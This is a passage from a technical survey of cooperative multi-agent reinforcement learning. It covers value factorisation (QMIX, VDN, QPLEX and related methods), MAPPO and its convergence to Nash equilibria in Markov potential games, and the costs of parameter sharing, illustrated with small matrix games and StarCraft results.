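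They also prove a lower bound on the probability that QMIX learns a suboptimal choice when exploration declines over time. The bound rises with the exploration rate, so more exploration can make the result worse. VDN's best responses show why. Action 1 beats action 3 only if the partner plays action 1 more than 25 times as often as action 2, so a team at the optimum stays there only if $\epsilon$ is below 1/9. A team that plays action 3 explores actions 1 and 2 equally often, so action 3 remains the best response. The effect of exploration depends on the payoffs, since a moderate amount leads VDN to the optimum in the two-by-two game.

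Wang and colleagues prove that VDN has an optimal stable set of values on nearly greedy data. They construct a bounded region of value functions that all select the optimal joint actions, and show that each round of fitting maps this region into itself. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees a stable set of values inside it. In their two-state example, VDN's values diverged on uniform data, but learning was stable with exploration rates of 0.1 and 0.01.

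### Stable points in other methods

Tao and colleagues generalise self-consistency to methods whose loss depends on the current greedy joint action in other ways, for example through weights. They hold the current greedy joint action fixed and minimise the loss. If the resulting greedy joint action is the same, they call it a stable point. A stable point is strong if every minimiser of the loss reproduces it, and weak if only some do. For QMIX they assume an exact monotonic fit, as in the derivation above.

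They find problems in three methods that try to overcome QMIX's limits:

- **Weighted QMIX**, which gives less weight to joint actions that look worse than the current choice, has games in which the optimum is not a stable point for any choice of weight.
- **QPLEX** has suboptimal stable points, so it can stay at a poor joint action once it has chosen it.
- **ResQ**, which adds a learned correction to a monotonic function, has the optimum as its only stable point, but a weak one.

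The two-by-two game shows how Weighted QMIX can lose the optimum. Suppose all joint actions are equally common in the data, the optimum has weight 1 and the others have weight $\alpha$. The best monotonic fit assigns $10/(1+\alpha)$ to both cells in column 1 and fits column 2 exactly. Its weighted error is $100\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, while the best fit that keeps row 1 as agent 1's greedy action has an error of $312.5\alpha$. In the best fit, the optimum ties for the highest joint value, but agent 1 values row 2 more than row 1, so the team plays the joint action worth 0. With $\alpha = 0.1$, which both research teams used in experiments, the team then keeps playing that joint action.

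This is a counterexample to a theorem in *Weighted QMIX*, which states that a small enough $\alpha$ always recovers the right joint action. The proof assumes that any other greedy joint action has a strictly higher joint value than the optimum, so it does not cover ties.

ResQ has a different weakness, in that its agents can choose a joint action that is not a Nash equilibrium even when the loss is zero. In Tao and colleagues' modified penalty game, its monotonic part can assign 9 to a joint action worth 0 and 8 to every other joint action, while the correction makes up the difference. The total then matches every payoff, but the agents act on the monotonic part and choose the joint action worth 0. Either agent could gain by changing only its own action. In a hunting task with eight predators, ResQ's returns fluctuated strongly, which Tao and colleagues attribute to this weak stability.

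They also prove that QMIX never settles on the joint action with the lowest payoff when there is little exploration by the whole team at once. That is a much weaker guarantee than a Nash equilibrium, and it is consistent with the two-by-two game, where QMIX settles on the second-worst cell.

### Why a complete function class is not enough

QPLEX can represent every value function that satisfies the individual-global-max condition, so it can fit the value of one joint action without fitting another less accurately. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this class of functions converges to the optimal values from any data that include every joint action. Their proof assumes that each round of fitting reaches the lowest possible error.

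Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which only makes local improvements. Ye and colleagues prove that for any method with a complete class, there are tasks and starting points from which gradient descent converges to a suboptimal policy. They explain that the condition must hold throughout training, which hinders the move from one greedy joint action to another. The theorem does not establish that such starting points are common.

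The penalty game shows this obstruction. Suppose the data cover all joint actions equally and both agents currently prefer action 2. Under the condition, QMIX cannot give the optimal joint action a higher value than the current one. The optimal action is worth 8 and the current one 0, so the best fit assigns 4 to both and matches every other value exactly. Its total squared error is 32.

To reach the optimum, at least one agent's preference has to switch to action 1. At the switch, that agent values both actions equally, so the condition forces a joint action worth −12 to tie for the highest joint value. The squared error is then at least 205. Gradient descent with small steps does not raise the error from 32 to 205, so it stays at the equilibrium worth 0, even though a fit with zero error exists.

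### Dropping the monotonicity constraint

Hu and colleagues propose removing the obstruction by letting the mixing network be any function of the individual values. The greedy joint action might then not maximise the joint value, but they argue that exploration that is mostly greedy corrects this by itself. According to their theorem, every solution that fits all payoffs perfectly but selects the wrong joint action is an unstable saddle point, so learning moves away from it.

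The theorem cannot be right as stated. In the one-shot games it covers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \mu(a)\,\big(y(a) - Q_{tot}(a)\big)^2,$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the positive probability of joint action $a$ under the current policy. This sum is never negative, so a point with zero loss is a global minimum. At a saddle point, some direction would have to lower the loss below zero. The second derivative in any direction $v$ confirms this. All the terms that involve changes in $\mu$ contain an error $y(a) - Q_{tot}(a)$, which is zero at such a point, and what remains is

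$$2\sum_a \mu(a)\,\big(v \cdot \nabla Q_{tot}(a)\big)^2 \ge 0.$$

The appendix does not derive the negative curvature that the theorem needs. It states that the curvature is negative and proportional in size to the payoff gained by switching to a better joint action. But payoffs enter the loss only through the errors, which are all zero. To prove that the correct solutions are stable, the appendix expands the loss and obtains a squared term like the one above. That expansion does not depend on the greedy joint action being optimal, so it also applies to the wrong solutions.

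A wrong solution is easy to construct. In the penalty game, both agents can assign the values 0, 1 and 2 to actions 1, 2 and 3, and an unrestricted mixing function can map each pair of values to the correct payoff. The agents then choose action 3 and receive 0. Every prediction error is zero, so no sample from the game changes the network.

The proof also assumes that switching one agent to its part of the optimum always raises the payoff, which is false at a suboptimal Nash equilibrium. In Hu and colleagues' own version of the penalty game, if both agents play the second action and one switches to the first, the payoff falls from 0 to −12. So even with the correct curvature, the argument would not rule out suboptimal Nash equilibria.

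The experimental results are better than the proof. Hu and colleagues used mostly greedy exploration to test the penalty game with a prize of 12 and a second matrix game with an optimum of 12 and many alternatives worth 10. Without the monotonicity constraint, the network learned every payoff to within rounding, and the agents chose the optimum in both games. QMIX chose a joint action worth 0 in the penalty game and one worth 10 in the second game.

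QTRAN also learned all the payoffs, and QPLEX chose the optimum in both games, although many of its other values were very inaccurate. Methods that keep or approximate the individual-global-max condition could therefore find the optimum. The results show that an unconstrained network can find the right solution, but they don't show that the wrong solutions are unstable.

Removing the constraint also caused problems in longer tasks. When Hu and colleagues removed it and changed nothing else in QMIX, the method performed very poorly on a difficult StarCraft map. Their full method adds a reward for visiting unfamiliar states and replaces the maximum in the target with the value of the joint action the team took next. The second change is needed because, without monotonicity, the agents' separate choices no longer reliably find that maximum.

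## MAPPO: all agents update at once from a shared advantage

Unlike QMIX, MAPPO adjusts the policies directly and needs no assumption about how the joint value splits into individual values. Because the reward is shared, agents that each follow the gradient of their own return all follow the gradient of the same function, which connects MAPPO to Nash equilibrium.

### One round of training

MAPPO trains policy networks and a critic with global information. Each round has four steps:

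1. All agents play with their current policies. The algorithm records what they observed, what they did, the rewards, and the probability each agent gave to the action it took.
2. The critic's estimates give a one-step advantage $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ for every time step. MAPPO combines it with those of later steps into $\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$. A $\lambda$ near 0 relies on the critic, and a $\lambda$ near 1 relies on the rewards that actually followed.
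3. Every agent takes several gradient steps on the clipped PPO objective, using its own probability ratio and the common advantage.
4. The critic learns to predict the observed returns. The algorithm then discards the data and starts again.

For a batch of $B$ time steps and $n$ agents, the policies maximise

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\min\big(\rho^i_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho^i_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big) + \sigma H\big(\pi^i(\cdot \mid o^i_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho^i_t = \frac{\pi^i_\theta(a^i_t \mid o^i_t)}{\pi^i_{\text{old}}(a^i_t \mid o^i_t)}.$$

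$H$ is the entropy of the agent's policy, weighted by a small coefficient $\sigma$ to keep the policy random enough to explore. Agents of the same kind usually share one network, but here each agent has its own and maximises its own terms of the sum.

In the penalty game, suppose both agents play action 1 with probability 1/2. Each then gains 4 per unit of probability it moves to action 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, accurate averages and no entropy bonus, each agent's objective is highest when it plays action 1 with probability 0.6. Each agent's objective rises by 0.4 from its own change. The return rises by 1.12, from −4 to −2.88, because neither objective includes the other agent's change and the two changes reinforce each other.

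### What the critic sees

Independent PPO (IPPO) uses the same objective, but its critic sees only the agent's own observation. The policies have the same inputs in both methods, so the methods differ only during training. A critic with more information should predict returns better and so make the gradient estimates less noisy.

Yu and colleagues (2021) tested four critic inputs in StarCraft. Joining all the agents' observations worked badly, especially with many agents, because the input became very large. The game's summary of the state did better but underperformed on hard maps, probably because it left out details such as which actions an agent had available. Adding the agent's own observation to that summary worked best, whether or not duplicated features were removed. With either version, the critic's estimates can differ slightly between agents, so the advantages are no longer identical.

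These are median win rates in per cent:

| StarCraft map | MAPPO, duplicates removed | MAPPO, duplicates kept | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Marines against 30 | 93.8 | 85.9 | 69.5 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 84.4 | 63.3 | 82.8 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 88.3 | 85.9 | 84.4 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

MAPPO and IPPO performed nearly equally on most of the 23 maps. The critic's input mattered more in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, MAPPO averaged 23.89 points out of 25 and IPPO 24.00, but with five players, MAPPO averaged 23.04 and IPPO only 20.75.

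The critic also predicted poorly when an agent had died during the battle, which was the case in about 20% of the time steps on most maps. Replacing the critic's input for a dead agent with zeros and the agent's identity number reduced the errors and raised win rates.

### Settings that affect stability

Yu and colleagues found that several ordinary PPO settings had to change for teams:

- **Value normalisation.** The critic learned returns rescaled by their running mean and standard deviation. This never hurt, and it was critical in a task where agents had to cover landmarks and returns ranged from below −200 to 0.
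- **Epochs.** An epoch is one pass over the batch. Single-agent PPO often makes tens of passes. In StarCraft, MAPPO did well with 5 or 10 but consistently learned worse policies with 15.
- **Mini-batches.** Single-agent PPO often splits a batch into 32 or 64 parts. MAPPO did best on 22 of 23 maps without any split, and with four parts it solved none of the selected maps.
- **Clipping.** An $\epsilon$ of 0.05 slowed learning on some maps but gave consistently high final win rates. Values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 often gave worse results, so Yu and colleagues recommend staying below 0.2.

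*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* hypothesizes that fewer epochs and tighter clipping help because each agent's teammates then change less between batches. This agrees with the convergence theory, which also requires small steps.

### Markov potential games

Most of that theory covers Markov potential games, in which the agents' rewards may differ. Leonardos and colleagues define them by the existence of one function $\Phi$, the potential, that tracks every agent's gain from a unilateral deviation:

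$$V^i_{(\hat\pi^i, \pi^{-i})}(s) - V^i_{(\pi^i, \pi^{-i})}(s) = \Phi_{(\hat\pi^i, \pi^{-i})}(s) - \Phi_{(\pi^i, \pi^{-i})}(s).$$

A cooperative Markov game is always a Markov potential game, since the common value function is itself a potential. When rewards differ, a Markov game can fail to be a potential game even if each of its states is one. In one of the paper's examples, agent A receives 2 per step in the first state and agent B receives 2 per step in the second, regardless of their actions. Each state alone is therefore a potential game. But the agents' actions determine the next state, and either agent can always counter the other's fixed choice, so the whole game is competitive and has no deterministic equilibrium.

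In a potential game, the gradient of agent $i$'s own return with respect to its policy equals the gradient of $\Phi$. With a shared reward, this is simply

$$\nabla_{\pi^i} J(\pi) \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

If all agents take a gradient step at once, the combined step is an ordinary gradient step on $J$. The agents don't need to know each other's policies, but each needs an accurate estimate of its own gradient. If a step would make some probabilities negative, each agent can correct its policy separately, and the result is the same as correcting the joint policy.

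### Why a stationary point is an equilibrium

A stationary point is a joint policy at which no small change raises $J$ to first order. In general, a function can be flat at a point and still have much higher values elsewhere. Gradient domination rules this out for a single agent with fixed teammates, because the agent's best possible gain is at most a constant times the slope:

$$J(\pi^i_*, \pi^{-i}) - J(\pi) \le C \max_{\hat\pi^i}\, (\hat\pi^i - \pi^i) \cdot \nabla_{\pi^i} J(\pi),$$

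where $\pi^i_*$ is agent $i$'s best response.

The slope is the sum of the agent's largest advantage in each state, weighted by how often the team visits that state under the current policy. The actual gain is a sum of advantages weighted by visits under the best response, so it can exceed the slope only if the best response visits some states more often than the current policy does. The constant $C$ bounds the ratio of visits under the best response to visits under the current policy.

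The warehouse robots act in a single state. If both lift with probability 1/2, lifting has an advantage of 1.5 for either robot and the discounted number of visits to the state is 2.5, so the slope towards always lifting is 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75. If one robot always lifts, the task ends sooner and the discounted number of visits falls to 5/3, so the gain is 5/3 × 1.5 = 2.5. This matches the rise in the return from 5 to 7.5.

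If the current policy never visits a state that the best response would reach, no finite $C$ exists. The slope can then be zero even though the agent could do better. The proofs therefore assume that every state has a positive probability of being visited.

When the slope is zero for every agent, no agent can gain alone, so the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. The converse also holds, as *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) states for general stochastic games. The inequality does not cover several agents deviating together. For example, at the penalty game's equilibria worth 0, every agent's slope is zero or negative, but the optimum is worth 8.

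### Convergence results

Leonardos and colleagues prove their bounds, of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ with exact gradients and $1/\varepsilon^6$ with sampled ones, for policies stored as tables of action probabilities. The bounds guarantee only that at least one joint policy reached during training is an ε-Nash equilibrium, and with sampled gradients this holds only in expectation. The sampled version also makes each agent explore, so that rare actions don't cause unbounded noise in the gradient estimates.

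Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, study a different update. The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that actions with small probabilities don't learn slowly just because the agent rarely takes them. For a table of policies it becomes

$$\pi^i_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi^i_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\, A^i_\pi(s, a)\Big),$$

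where $\eta$ is the step size. The policies themselves converge to a Nash equilibrium, which is stronger than one of them coming close. In a routing game with four agents, ordinary gradients took about 2,000 iterations to settle and natural gradients about 50.

The proof assumes that every action starts with a positive probability, because this update can never raise a probability of 0. It also assumes that the points where the update stops are isolated. The penalty game violates the second assumption, since the agents can split their choices between actions 2 and 3 in any way. This doesn't matter here because the two actions always have equal advantages, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes.

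Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, prove a convergence rate. They show that the largest gain any agent could make by deviating, averaged over the iterations, falls below $\varepsilon$ after a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The bound also grows as the gap between an agent's best and second-best actions shrinks, so they assume this gap stays above zero in the limit. In the penalty game, the gap is $|32p - 12|$ when the partner plays action 1 with probability $p$, so learning starts slowly when $p$ is near the threshold of 3/8.

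The proofs require very small step sizes. The last column lists them for 8 agents with 4 actions each, 2 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, with the other constants set to 1 and $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1 where the step size depends on it.

| Update | Guarantee | Largest step covered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | One of the first policies is an ε-equilibrium, order $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
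| Sampled gradient | The same in expectation, order $1/\varepsilon^6$ | $8 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| Exact natural gradient (2021 proof) | Policies converge, no rate | $4 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Exact natural gradient (2023 proof) | Average gain from deviating, order $1/\varepsilon$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The steps of ordinary and natural gradients are not directly comparable, but all of them are far smaller than anyone would use. For the first row, the theorem allows about $10^{15}$ iterations. Leonardos and colleagues ran a congestion game of this size with a step of $10^{-4}$, several thousand times larger than their theorem covers, and all ten runs reached the expected equilibrium, so the bounds are very cautious. The step size still has a limit, because learning no longer converged consistently with a step of $10^{-3}$.

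Giannou and colleagues show that policy gradient learners that start near a strict deterministic equilibrium converge to it with high probability, even when they estimate gradients from single episodes. This holds for a poor strict equilibrium as much as for the best one.

### Why large simultaneous steps can lower the return

In the penalty game, suppose the agents change their probabilities of action 1 by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. The return changes by

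$$(32p_2 - 12)\,\Delta_1 + (32p_1 - 12)\,\Delta_2 + 32\,\Delta_1\Delta_2.$$

The first two terms are the expected gains from each agent's change alone, and the last term appears only when both agents change. Dividing both steps by ten divides the first two terms by ten and the last by a hundred, so the expected gains outweigh the last term when the steps are small enough.

Suppose agent 1 starts by playing action 1 with probability 1/2 and agent 2 with probability 1/4, which gives a return of −5. Agent 1's update lowers its probability of playing action 1 because agent 2 rarely plays it, while agent 2's update raises its own because agent 1 often does.

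| Step size | Agent 1's new probability | Agent 2's new probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.4375 | 0.3125 | −4.625 |
| 1/32 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −4.5 |
| 1/16 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0.75 | −9 |

With a step of 1/16, the agents swap places every round, forever. With a step of 1/8, either agent's change alone would raise the return to −3, but the two changes together lower it to −9. HAPPO avoids this by updating the agents one after another.

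Clipping limits each agent's change, but many small changes can add up. Suppose 27 agents each go or stay with probability 1/2, and the reward is minus the squared difference between the number who go and 14. The expected reward is −7. On average slightly too few agents go, so any one agent could raise the expected reward to −6.90 by alone increasing its probability of going to 0.6, the clipping limit for $\epsilon = 0.2$. If all 27 do this, too many go and the expected reward falls to −11.32. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the simultaneous update raises it to −6.80.

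Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, also recommend tighter clipping for larger teams. They point out that PPO's theory applies to the ratio of joint policies, which is the product of the agents' ratios. If 27 agents each keep their ratio below 1.2, the product can still reach 137. In their StarCraft experiments, the best clipping range depended strongly on the number of agents.

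They also offer a guarantee for separate ratios. Let $\alpha$ be the sum of all the agents' policy changes, measured in total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability), and let $\xi$ be the largest possible advantage. Up to a common factor, the improvement is at least the sum of the agents' expected gains minus

$$\frac{2n\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

However, the expected gains total at most $2\xi\alpha$, so the bound is positive only if $\gamma < 1/(n+1)$, or 1/3 for two agents. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is at least 198 times the largest possible gain. Smaller steps don't help, because the largest possible gain and the penalty both shrink in proportion to $\alpha$. In the single-agent theorem, the penalty shrinks with $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step guarantees improvement. This theorem therefore does not show that MAPPO improves the return at every update,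 although the advice to clip more tightly is sound.

### What this means for MAPPO

MAPPO meets some of the conditions in the convergence proofs and breaks others.

| Condition | Does MAPPO meet it? |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | Yes |
| Accurate gradients | Roughly, on the first step of each batch; later steps use data from older policies |
| Small steps | Not by design; epochs and clipping limit them only loosely |
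| A separate table entry for every state | No, it uses neural networks |
| Every state visited | Depends on the game and on exploration |
| Full observation | Not in most of its applications |

At the start of each batch, all ratios are 1, so clipping has no effect. Apart from the entropy bonus, the first gradient step follows an estimate of the policy gradient. MAPPO weights all time steps in the batch equally instead of discounting later ones, but with tabular policies this changes only how much weight each state gets.

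Later steps on the same batch depart further from the theory, because each agent's ratio corrects for the change in its own policy but not for the changes in its teammates' policies. MAPPO also rescales the advantages in each batch, so its steps do not automatically shrink near an equilibrium.

The entropy bonus shifts the stopping points slightly. In a one-shot game without advantage rescaling, an agent that maximises its return plus $\sigma$ times its entropy loses at most $\sigma \log k$ in return, where $k$ is its number of actions. With three actions per agent and $\sigma = 0.01$, the agents' joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of about 0.011.

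Proving convergence requires further assumptions when agents observe only part of the state. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, prove convergence to an approximate equilibrium for agents that remember only a recent window of observations and actions. They assume that old information loses its influence at a steady rate and that each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state. StarCraft units that fight the same enemies violate the second assumption.

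Tabular MAPPO with accurate advantages, no entropy bonus and visits to every state cannot converge to a joint policy that some agent could improve on by changing only its own policy, because the next gradient step would change that agent's policy. So if it converges, it should converge to a Nash equilibrium. This does not prove that MAPPO converges, and with neural networks it can stop at a joint policy that is not a Nash equilibrium. Fox and colleagues listed the convergence of trust region methods, the family PPO comes from, as an open question for Markov potential games in general.

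### Which equilibrium the agents reach

If both agents in the penalty game start with the same probability of action 1, the outcome depends on whether that probability is above or below the threshold of 3/8, even with a better critic. Untrained agents that choose uniformly start at 1/3. With accurate averages and $\epsilon = 0.2$, one full MAPPO update lowers both probabilities to 0.267 and a second lowers them to 0.213. The probabilities keep falling by at least a fifth per batch, and the agents move towards the equilibria worth 0. Agents that start at 0.4 move to 0.48 and then on to the optimum.

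When the agents start with unequal probabilities, the form of the update also affects where they end. Small ordinary gradient steps on the probabilities lead to the optimum when the starting probabilities sum to more than 3/4, so the agents reach it if agent 1 starts at 0.12 and agent 2 at 0.65 (a sum of 0.77). With small natural gradient steps and the same start for agent 2, agent 1 would have to start above about 0.147. From 0.12, its probability rises so slowly that agent 2's probability of action 1 falls too far first, and the agents end at 0.

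The game with which Ye and colleagues illustrate their Theorem 4.1, on whole regions of bad starting points, has these payoffs:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | −30 | −30 |
| Action 2 | −30 | 5 | −30 |
| Action 3 | −30 | −30 | 1 |

Each match is a strict equilibrium. If both agents play action 2 and each moves a share $\delta$ of its probability to action 1, the return is $5 - 70\delta + 75\delta^2$. For small $\delta$, the loss from mismatches outweighs the gain from switching together.

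The proof of the theorem uses the same comparison for a game with payoffs 1, 2, 3 and so on along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Each match has a region around it that the agents can leave only by first accepting a lower return. Small gradient steps never lower the return, so agents in that region stay there. Ye and colleagues assume that the policies depend smoothly on their parameters, with bounded derivatives. They also assume that the network can represent every combination of independent policies, so a larger network doesn't remove the problem.

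Uniform play is a good starting point in this game because the three actions then earn −16.7, −18.3 and −19.7 on average, which moves the agents towards the match worth 10. Starting both agents with the slightly uneven probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 is enough to move them towards the match worth 5 instead, because action 2 then earns −16 and action 1 earns −18. If both agents start from the same policy, drawn at random from all possible policies, small natural gradient steps lead to the match worth 10 in 39% of cases, the match worth 5 in 33% and the match worth 1 in 28%.

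## Parameter sharing: what happens when all agents use one policy

MAPPO and QMIX usually give all agents of the same kind one network. Each agent feeds its own observation into the network, which trains on all the agents' experience, so each time step of a ten-agent game provides ten samples for one set of parameters. Sharing also shrinks the set of joint policies, which helps agents learn efficiently, according to *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026). But the smaller set may leave out the best joint policy, and the convergence results for MAPPO assume that each agent can change its policy separately.

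A joint policy is symmetric if all agents use the same policy:

$$\pi^1 = \pi^2 = \dots = \pi^n.$$

The agents can still act differently, because they draw their actions independently and may observe different things. But two agents with the same input have the same probability of taking each action.

### The taxi game

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the restriction with two self-driving taxis. One group of people wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The team receives 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both drive to the same destination. If the taxis go to work with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the return is

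$$J = 1 + p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

The team earns the maximum return of 2 when the taxis go to different destinations. A shared policy forces $p = q$, so the return is $1 + 2p(1-p)$, which peaks at 1.5 when each taxi tosses a fair coin. This symmetric optimum is a Nash equilibrium, because either destination earns an expected 1.5 against a partner that tosses a fair coin, so neither taxi can improve the return by changing its policy alone. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the XOR game.

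Sharing restricts QMIX even more, because its agents act greedily. Two taxis with the same value network and input choose the same destination unless the two destinations' values tie exactly, so they earn a reward of 1. Either taxi could raise this to 2 by switching alone, so their joint policy isn't an equilibrium.

In the penalty game, parameter sharing doesn't exclude the optimum, because the optimum is symmetric. But sharing doesn't make the optimum easier to reach, because a shared policy that plays action 1 with probability below 3/8 still moves towards the equilibria worth 0.

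### How much sharing can cost

In the paper that introduced HAPPO, Kuba and colleagues show that the loss can grow exponentially with the team. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team receives 1 if the first half of the agents all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. If every agent chooses 0 with probability $\theta$, the expected reward is

$$2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2} \le \frac{2}{2^n},$$

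with equality at $\theta = 1/2$. Ten agents with separate policies can earn 1, but with a shared policy they earn at most 1/512. Tossing coins is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium, since against nine coin-tossers both numbers succeed equally often.

Part of the loss arises because the reward depends on which agents choose 0. If the reward required only that exactly half the team choose 0, ten agents each tossing a fair coin would succeed about a quarter of the time. But a reward that treats all agents alike can still make success just as unlikely. In the permutation game of Fu and colleagues, $n$ agents have $n$ actions each and receive 1 only if all their actions differ. The best shared policy chooses uniformly and succeeds with probability $n!/n^n$.

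| The team receives 1 if | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first half chooses one number, the second half the other | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| Any half chooses one number, the rest the other | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.246 |
| All agents choose different actions | 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.0004 |

In all these games the agents have identical inputs. When their inputs differ, one policy can give them different tasks. *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) studies games in which swapping agents changes neither the transitions nor the rewards, and each agent observes the full state from its own viewpoint. In one such game, robots must cover several landmarks, and a single policy can send the leftmost robot to the leftmost landmark, the next robot to the next landmark, and so on.

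Chen and colleagues state that the best shared policy in such games always matches the team optimum, but this holds only if the agents are in different local states. Their proof compares a state with the one in which two agents have swapped places, and if both agents are in the same local state, swapping them changes nothing. When both taxis start in the same situation, the taxi game meets all the conditions of their definition, yet the best shared policy falls 0.5 short of the team optimum.

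Memory can also break the tie. If the taxis play every day, they can each toss a coin until they split up, then keep repeating their last choice. On average they fail on one day, so the total expected loss is 1, however long they continue. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy of this kind for a repeated matching game.

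Private information can make the loss from sharing a policy small even in a single round. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, two robots want a resource that only one can use. Each values it at 6 or 4 with equal probability and knows only its own value. If only one robot is aggressive, it gets the resource. If both are cautious, one of them gets it at random, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. Under the best shared policy, a robot is aggressive with probability 1/6 when its value is 6 and is otherwise cautious. This policy earns 5.04 on average, while letting only one designated robot be aggressive earns 5.25. The paper reports 4.28 for the shared policy because it counts every random allocation as worth 4, although the average is 5 when the robots' values differ and 6 when both are 6.

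### Why symmetric local optima are Nash equilibria

The coin-tossing taxis are an instance of a general theorem. A symmetry of a game is a way of reordering the agents' policies among them that leaves the payoff unchanged, whatever those policies are. Suppose agents share a policy only if some symmetry can move one into the other's place. Emmons and colleagues prove that in a common-payoff game, any local optimum among such joint policies is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, even to one that the others don't use.

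The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an agent could gain $g > 0$ by switching to action $a$. Let all $k$ agents that share its policy switch to $a$ with a small probability $\delta$ each, independently. The probability that exactly one switches is about $k\delta$, and by symmetry the expected gain is $g$ whichever agent it is. Two or more switch with a probability of order $\delta^2$, so

$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} = k\delta g + O(\delta^2).$$

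If the agents all switch with a small enough probability $\delta$, the return rises, even if switching together is disastrous. The shared policy was therefore not a local optimum. For example, if both taxis go to work with probability 0.4, they earn 1.48. If one of them always went to work instead, they would earn 1.6, a gain of 0.12. If both switch to work with probability $\delta$, the return changes by $0.24\delta - 0.72\delta^2$, where the coefficient 0.24 is twice the gain from one taxi switching.

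The theorem fails if agents share a policy without being interchangeable. In another version of the taxi game, one taxi has a permit only for the work entrance and the other only for the home entrance. The return is $1 + p - q$, which equals 1 for every shared policy, so every shared policy is a local optimum. If both toss coins, the first taxi could gain 0.5 by always going to work, but the second would lose 0.5 by doing so, and these effects cancel in the shared update. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) explains that a shared policy gradient step amounts, on average, to picking one agent at random and improving its reward while the others keep the current policy.

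Assigning the permits at random in each episode restores the symmetry if each taxi observes its own permit. A shared policy can then earn 2 by sending each taxi where its permit is valid.

The converse of the theorem is false. If the team receives 1 when the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise, tossing coins is an equilibrium with an expected reward of 0.5, but it is the worst symmetric joint policy.

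The result is robust to small errors. If each payoff is off by at most $\varepsilon$, a symmetric local optimum of the original game is still a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Once a shared policy has reached a local optimum, retraining a single agent cannot raise the return, so any improvement requires changing at least two agents.

Emmons and colleagues name several limits. The proof needs policies that can move a little probability to any single action, which Gaussian policies over continuous actions cannot do. It also assumes that each agent chooses a complete plan at random before the game starts. Policies in reinforcement learning are usually behavioural, which means they randomise afresh at every step. The two kinds are equivalent only if agents remember everything they have seen and done. In practice, it may be impossible to verify how close a trained policy is to a local optimum.

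With full observation and a table of action probabilities, the conclusion also holds for behavioural policies if the agents visit every state. When swapping agents leaves the game unchanged, all agents have the same gradient if they use the same policy, and the shared gradient is the sum of these. If the shared gradient gives no direction of improvement, neither does any agent's own gradient. Gradient domination then implies that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

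Sharing makes the search space smaller but does not always make the search easier. In a one-shot common-payoff game, picking the highest entry in the payoff table gives an equilibrium. But Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding an approximate symmetric equilibrium is CLS-complete. CLS is a class of problems that gradient descent can solve in principle but for which no generally efficient algorithm is known. Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, prove that the problem is this hard even with two agents.

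### When several agents change together

Even if no agent can improve on a symmetric optimum by changing its policy alone, a small joint change may still raise the return. For example, if one taxi raises its probability of going to work from 0.5 to 0.6 and the other lowers its own from 0.5 to 0.4, the return rises from 1.5 to 1.52.

Emmons and colleagues prove that in non-degenerate games, a symmetric local optimum is also a local optimum among all joint policies if and only if it is deterministic. Non-degeneracy rules out two kinds of equilibrium:

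- deterministic equilibria in which at least two agents are indifferent between their action and another;
- mixed equilibria in which randomising makes no difference, because an agent's payoff is the same for all the actions it mixes, whatever the others draw.

At a non-degenerate deterministic equilibrium, at most one agent can switch actions without loss. Any small deviation, except one by that agent alone, therefore causes a first-order loss that outweighs the second-order gains from agents changing together. At a mixed equilibrium, an agent loses nothing by shifting probability among the actions it already mixes. Some group of agents can therefore shift without loss until another agent strictly prefers one of its actions, and they all gain if that agent shifts too.

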